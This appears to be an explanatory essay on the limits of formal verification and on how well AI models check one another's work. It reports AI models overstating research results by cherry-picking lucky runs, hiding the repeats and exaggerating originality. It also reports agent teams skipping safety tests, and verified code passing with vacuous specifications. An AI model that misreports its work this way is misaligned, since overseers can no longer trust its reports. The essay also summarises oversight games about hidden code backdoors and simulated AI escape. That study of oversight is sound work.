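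In September the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting an absurdly short proof as correct. This time the kernel's logic was sound, and the fault lay in a low-level function for cutting up text. A later release note in the Lean Language Reference lists more kernel fixes, some for bugs that comparator would have missed unless the user also ran a checker such as nanoda. In early 2026, Claude also helped find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another widely used proof assistant.

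These failures came from programs that did not follow Lean's rules correctly, not from incompleteness, and fixing the programs removed the contradictions. People can find such mistakes by verifying the code. Carneiro found and fixed a soundness bug while working on Lean4Lean.

A repaired kernel can also recheck every old proof, so a kernel bug is easier to recover from than a human referee's mistake, provided that people kept the proofs and rerun the check. Until they do, a customer who used the faulty kernel to check an untrusted supplier's safety proof cannot rule out that the proof depends on the bug. If the kernel accepts even one contradiction, every other statement can be proved from it.

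### A correct proof of a different statement

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Three that had no Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. According to Buzzard, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but the code for about 38 of these, or 13 percent, does not state the paper's main theorem.

One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is not the conjecture but Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, and Buzzard suspects that the company published while some of the formalisations were unfinished. Lean's kernel made no mistake, but a reader who saw only that the paper was "checked in Lean" could easily conclude that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture.

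Buzzard therefore first asks of any AI-written Lean project whether its statement matches the one in the paper, and then whether the code compiles. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody has yet run all the tests he recommends, although he has no reason to expect them to fail.

An expert can answer the first question in a minute for a theorem such as Fermat's. For others, it takes much more work because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

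The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal statement means, including those of most of the "sporadic" groups, which belong to no regular family. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

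If a definition described the wrong group, the list would lack a real one, so the theorem would be false and Lean would have rejected any proof. But if a faulty definition added groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem could still be true, and it would be easier to prove.

According to *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), no program exists to compare the formal statement with the original, because ordinary mathematical language has no formal definition that a program could use. The paper proposes using fixed rules to turn the Lean statement back into textbook prose, which a mathematician then compares with the original. The mathematician doesn't have to trust a language model's description of the code, but still has to notice any difference.

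If both statements are formal, a proof can sometimes settle whether they are equivalent. The Fermat project avoided the problem by using the library's own statement. A new theorem may have no trusted statement to start from.

AI systems have also lagged behind in writing the right statement. In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to an hour per Python program to write a Lean version, state theorems about what the program should do and prove them. Every file from OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.4, and from Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, passed Lean's type check. But a file can pass with gaps marked "sorry", and on average Codex completed proofs for only 24 percent of the theorems it stated, and Claude Code for only 11 percent.

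Most of the theorems also differed from the ones that human curators had chosen. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the agent's theorems match the curators' in meaning, Codex scored 0.102 and Claude Code 0.098. The best of the five systems scored 0.156. These scores are rough because another language model assigned them, and both agents used older models than the one that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. Still, they show that passing the type check is very weak evidence that a file contains a useful theorem.

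*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) found a similar gap in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can attach a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the program's result. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

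Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a published method for writing verified programs. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of its solutions to a standard set of programming tasks. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to a definition in the separate specification file. The example in the method's prompt also had no postcondition, so the model was largely copying it. The 1.9 percent figure understates the number of useful guarantees, because it excludes meaningful postconditions written out in full inside the program.

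Their own system requires each postcondition to refer to the specification, but 11 percent of its verified programs on one set of tasks and 15 percent on another still failed tests not shown to the system. A partial remedy is to test the specification as well as the program, by checking whether it rules out some wrong answers. The answer 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would have exposed the weak postcondition.

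In all these cases the specification was wrong or missing. The verifier correctly checked what it was given, so more computing power or stronger axioms would not have helped.

### Proofs that programs do not crash

Some useful specifications are much easier to write. Almost everybody agrees that a program should not crash, and programmers already test for this by fuzzing, or running the program on huge numbers of partly random inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes many widely used open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem that turned such tests into proofs.

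A fuzz test passes inputs to a library at a particular entry point. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Each proof shows that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have tested them all.

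EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the assumptions:

- the program is a single self-contained file that runs one thread at a time;
- it runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory;
- Linux behaves as the formal model describes.

The guarantee does not cover other entry points or other kinds of bug, and it applies only to the RISC-V version of each program. Most phones and laptops use different processors, so they run different machine code compiled from the same library.

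The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, including around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. It also reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Where Claude had to repair a program first, the guarantee applies to the repaired version.

The limits on input and memory make the question decidable, so undecidability is no obstacle to these proofs. Claude failed to find proofs for some programs, and Anthropic has published the specifications for those programs. A failed attempt does not show whether a program has an undiscovered bug or needs a longer or cleverer proof.

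Proving facts about compiled code instead of source code removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Even if a proof about the source code is correct, the compiler can introduce a bug. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most desktop computers. Such a proof requires a detailed model of the processor, which may contain mistakes.

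Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond proving the absence of crashes. It proves security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. An AI agent wrote the specification under human guidance. Other agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the system accepted only if Lean's kernel checked them against the approved specification. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specification and the model of the processor. That is about one line for every 250 lines of proof, and few enough for a team to read.

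In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) doubts that this is enough. A bug report is easy to check, because anyone can run the program and watch it fail. A proof makes a claim about every input, and a mistake in a definition, the model of the machine or the prover can undermine the whole claim. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they verified and under what assumptions. This is good advice, which Anthropic and DeepMind largely follow by listing their assumptions. Testing needs fewer assumptions but leaves nearly all inputs unexamined, so the advice isn't a reason to prefer it.

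A verified compression program was still affected by two bugs that its proofs did not cover. Gopinathan, who also reported the Collatz bug, used a fuzzer and Claude to attack a Lean implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error he found in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. An extract on the blog jmason.ie (2026) mentions a second bug, which an attacker could use to stop the program working. Nobody had written a specification that ruled it out. The extract also describes how hard it was to find any errors at all.

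Verification had moved the remaining risk into the runtime and the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) see the same change across the industry in *The proof is in the spec*. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult work is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. A kernel cannot do that work because it has no information about what people wanted the program to do.

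## How well do AI models check their peers when there is no formal proof?

People often use one AI model to check another's work on tasks that have no formal specification, such as writing a proof in ordinary prose, running a machine-learning experiment, or designing software that has to trade safety against cost. No proof kernel can check this work, so only experiments can show how well a peer model does it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models caught many errors, but they tended to miss the same errors as one another, and in teams they often did not check at all.

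### Is checking easier than producing?

Many methods for improving language models assume that a model judges answers better than it produces them. Complexity theory supports this for puzzles such as Sudoku, where the finished grid contains everything the checker needs. It offers less support for prose proofs, which leave out steps that an expert reader can supply. A checker that can't supply them can't tell a harmless omission from a real gap, so checking a proof takes some of the same skill as writing it.

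Accepting a proof is also harder than rejecting it. *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* points out that one fatal flaw is enough to reject a proof, but accepting it means confirming every case, every condition of every theorem it uses, and every link to the conclusion. A model that is good at spotting flaws may therefore still be unreliable when it approves a proof.

Factual answers may come with no evidence. If a model says that a bridge opened in 1931, a second model with no reference source can only compare the date with what it learned in training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found models no better at checking answers than at producing them on a standard set of factual questions, and another in which they were worse at checking. It attributes the first result to heavy coverage of the facts in training data, and notes that the second study used a different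 kind of task.

### Models as graders of proofs

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested models on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They inserted errors into correct proofs to lower the score by a chosen number of points out of seven, and two experts graded the results. Their main measure of agreement is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

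The two experts' grades had an agreement score of 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model scored 0.53. With a standard prompt, three of the four models that Ospanov and colleagues examined most closely graded too generously, by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average.

Part of the shortfall came from how the researchers used the models. In their own method, a model first argues for each possible grade and then repeatedly rates those arguments. The method raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63, but it needs a correct solution to compare against.

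Even a cheap model can grade proofs well when it has a correct solution to compare them with. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a reference solution and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with those of human experts on 200 attempted proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, agreed with the experts 87.5 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5 percent of the time. The difference is small enough to be noise, although Opus cost about a hundred times as much. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the experts 71.5 percent of the time. Grayzel contrasts this result with *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), where judges had no reference solution and the cheap ones were about 10 percent less accurate than the frontier ones.

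A peer checking a new research result has to work in the harder setting, without a reference solution. *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs* reports that a model judging a proof as a whole can miss a subtle flaw when other statements in the proof are plausible. Measuring how well models do is also laborious, because someone has to establish which steps are wrong. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human work to build a test of step-by-step checking.

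Human graders also disagree with each other, so a model that differs from one expert is not necessarily wrong. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, a model judge agreed with two experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.48 to 0.64 between the model and an expert, and 0.52 to 0.57 between the two experts.

Results were less favourable for university coursework. According to *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants gave the same rating for solution quality 87 percent of the time, while the model matched them only 63 to 67 percent. The model had often found a real mistake but penalised it more severely than the assistants did. It also sometimes marked students down for taking a different approach from the instructor's.

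These figures don't follow from any theorem. A proof of P ≠ NP, for example, would not help predict whether a trained model will grade an Olympiad proof too generously or a student's proof too harshly. The models in these studies are also older than the strongest ones of December 2026, which may grade better.

### What a second checker adds

A second checker is most useful when it misses different errors from the first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. They started from a formula that corrects for chance:

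$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. If they match on 91 percent of questions, $k$ is $0.09/0.18$, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the formula so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

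Nine models judged free-text answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65.

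Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 51 percent to 41 percent.

Earlier work had found that models favour their own output, so some public rankings do not let a model judge itself. Goel and colleagues found that the bias extends to similar models, which means this precaution is not enough. In 2026, Ospanov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write extra flawed proofs and left only that model out of their comparison of graders.

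Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Two leading models may therefore make a worse pair of checkers than their individual accuracy suggests.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of two checkers passes a flawed proof with probability $p$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. The probability that both pass it is

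$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p=10$ percent and independent errors, both checkers pass a flawed proof 1 percent of the time, so the second checker catches nine tenths of the flawed proofs that the first one passes. With $\rho=0.5$, both pass a flawed proof 5.5 percent of the time, so the second checker catches fewer than half. Adding more checkers may not help much. If all checkers give the same verdict in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, a hundred of them will unanimously pass a flawed proof 5 percent of the time.

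Grayzel's data show a similar loss. Human experts rejected 659 of the 1,000 proofs in the full set. The published precision and recall imply that the three cheap judges wrongly passed about 63, 120 and 183 of these. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 3 flawed proofs would have passed all three, but about 45 did. Requiring all three to pass a proof therefore reduced false passes only from the strictest judge's 63 to 45, and it rejected about a dozen more good proofs.

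Borderline cases explain some of the overlap. A proof that the experts gave 4 or 5 points counted as a fail, but the judges were told to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round up or down.

Repeated checks work much better in an interactive proof, because the verifier makes new random choices each time. Zhang and colleagues' theorem about questioning an AI system requires a known limit on the chance that a false claim passes each check, whatever happened in the earlier ones, but the checks don't have to be independent. In the example with $\rho=0.5$, a flawed proof that has passed the first checker passes the second 55 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if the checks were independent. This loss can be calculated once the correlation is known, but no theorem implied that models would share so many errors.

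### How the odds change with ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when overseer and overseen differ in ability. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. Each model received one score for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. With scores $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

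$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard and a Houdini with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. But two models of equal general ability can have unequal scores in these roles, because some games favour the Guard and others favour the Houdini. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by a public ranking based on users' preferences, and compared it with performance in four games. The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability and the Guard may work through intermediate models.

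| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the killer among the players | Both roles improve, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden change to a program | Both roles improve, the Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | The Guard improves, the Houdini does not | 9.4% |

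The figure for debate looks the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

In Backdoor Code, a Guard had the advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. Even against the weakest Guards, the strongest Houdinis hardly ever won more than half their games. More capable models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no better hidden than those from weaker models. However, the backdoors were simple and often obvious to a person.

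Under the estimates in the table, a trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, which can then oversee a stronger one still. Whether this chain works better than a direct check depends on the Guard's odds against an equally able Houdini. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, and each role gains one point for every point of general ability. A direct check on a Houdini 400 points more able then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each check succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, the direct check succeeds 9 percent of the time and the two-step chain 6 percent.

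In a chain of equally able systems, no system has to check a more able one, but failures still accumulate. With the same 400-point advantage, each check succeeds ten times in eleven, so ten independent checks in a row all succeed only 39 percent of the time.

No theorem predicted how the scores would change with ability. Engels and colleagues fitted that relationship to games between models from early 2025 or before, in which they told the Houdinis to misbehave. Theory does explain why extra ability sometimes doesn't help. Engels and colleagues first tested their method on a game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21, however clever the opponent is. A sumcheck verifier is similarly protected against a more capable prover, but nobody knows a comparable strategy for judging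 code or research.

### Checking within a team

A model that can check its own work may not do so as part of a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which alone comes to $1,080 per patient.

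The researchers ran each model about 30 times as a single agent doing all the work and about 30 times as a team, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all using the same model. For Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with the teams' programs than with the single agent's. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

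More capable models did not always have a wider gap. In a second task, where the agents had to recommend news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts to find out what had gone wrong on the sepsis task. Teams using Mythos Preview were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would miss patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they noticed it. Across all the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. On the news task, these behaviours consistently helped explain the gap only for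 Opus 4.7.

Peer review did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file.

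The safety lead used the same model as everyone else, so it had no extra skill. The coders could already run the tests, and the 95 percent target was precise, so neither incompleteness nor the amount of computation required explains why they so often did not check. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a formal theory of diffused responsibility by Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao, but say it does not predict their findings. The theory concerns outcomes that several agents could each have prevented, not whether agents who would act when alone stop acting in a group.

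The study covers only Claude models. The two goals also conflicted, so a low safety score partly reflects how a team chose between them. Even so, if several agents each look at only one part and approve, their approvals are weak evidence about the whole.

### Research reports that overstate the results

Checking a research result is harder when the report leaves out what the checker needs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each try to invent a new training technique, with 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time per model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Sol's technique, apparently copied from older methods, achieved 15 percent of that method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable's technique brought no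 improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and benefited from the lucky ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the new technique has no effect. The transcripts show that both models recognised that repeating runs would inflate their scores, but Fable's report mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports also overstated the techniques' originality.

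People discovered this by examining the work behind the reports. Owen and Bye did not test whether another model would have caught it, but a peer that read only Sol's report could not have known about the repeated runs. With the records of every run, it could have counted them. With enough computing time, it could also have repeated the experiment a fixed number of times and averaged the scores. To judge whether the technique was new, the peer would have had to compare it with earlier research, and there is no similarly routine test for that.

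No theorem predicted that the models would exaggerate, although interactive proofs are designed for provers that might.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the people who had written the paper graded the result. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected the research both times. The graders had already answered the question themselves, and a peer asked to vouch for research on an unanswered question would not have that advantage.
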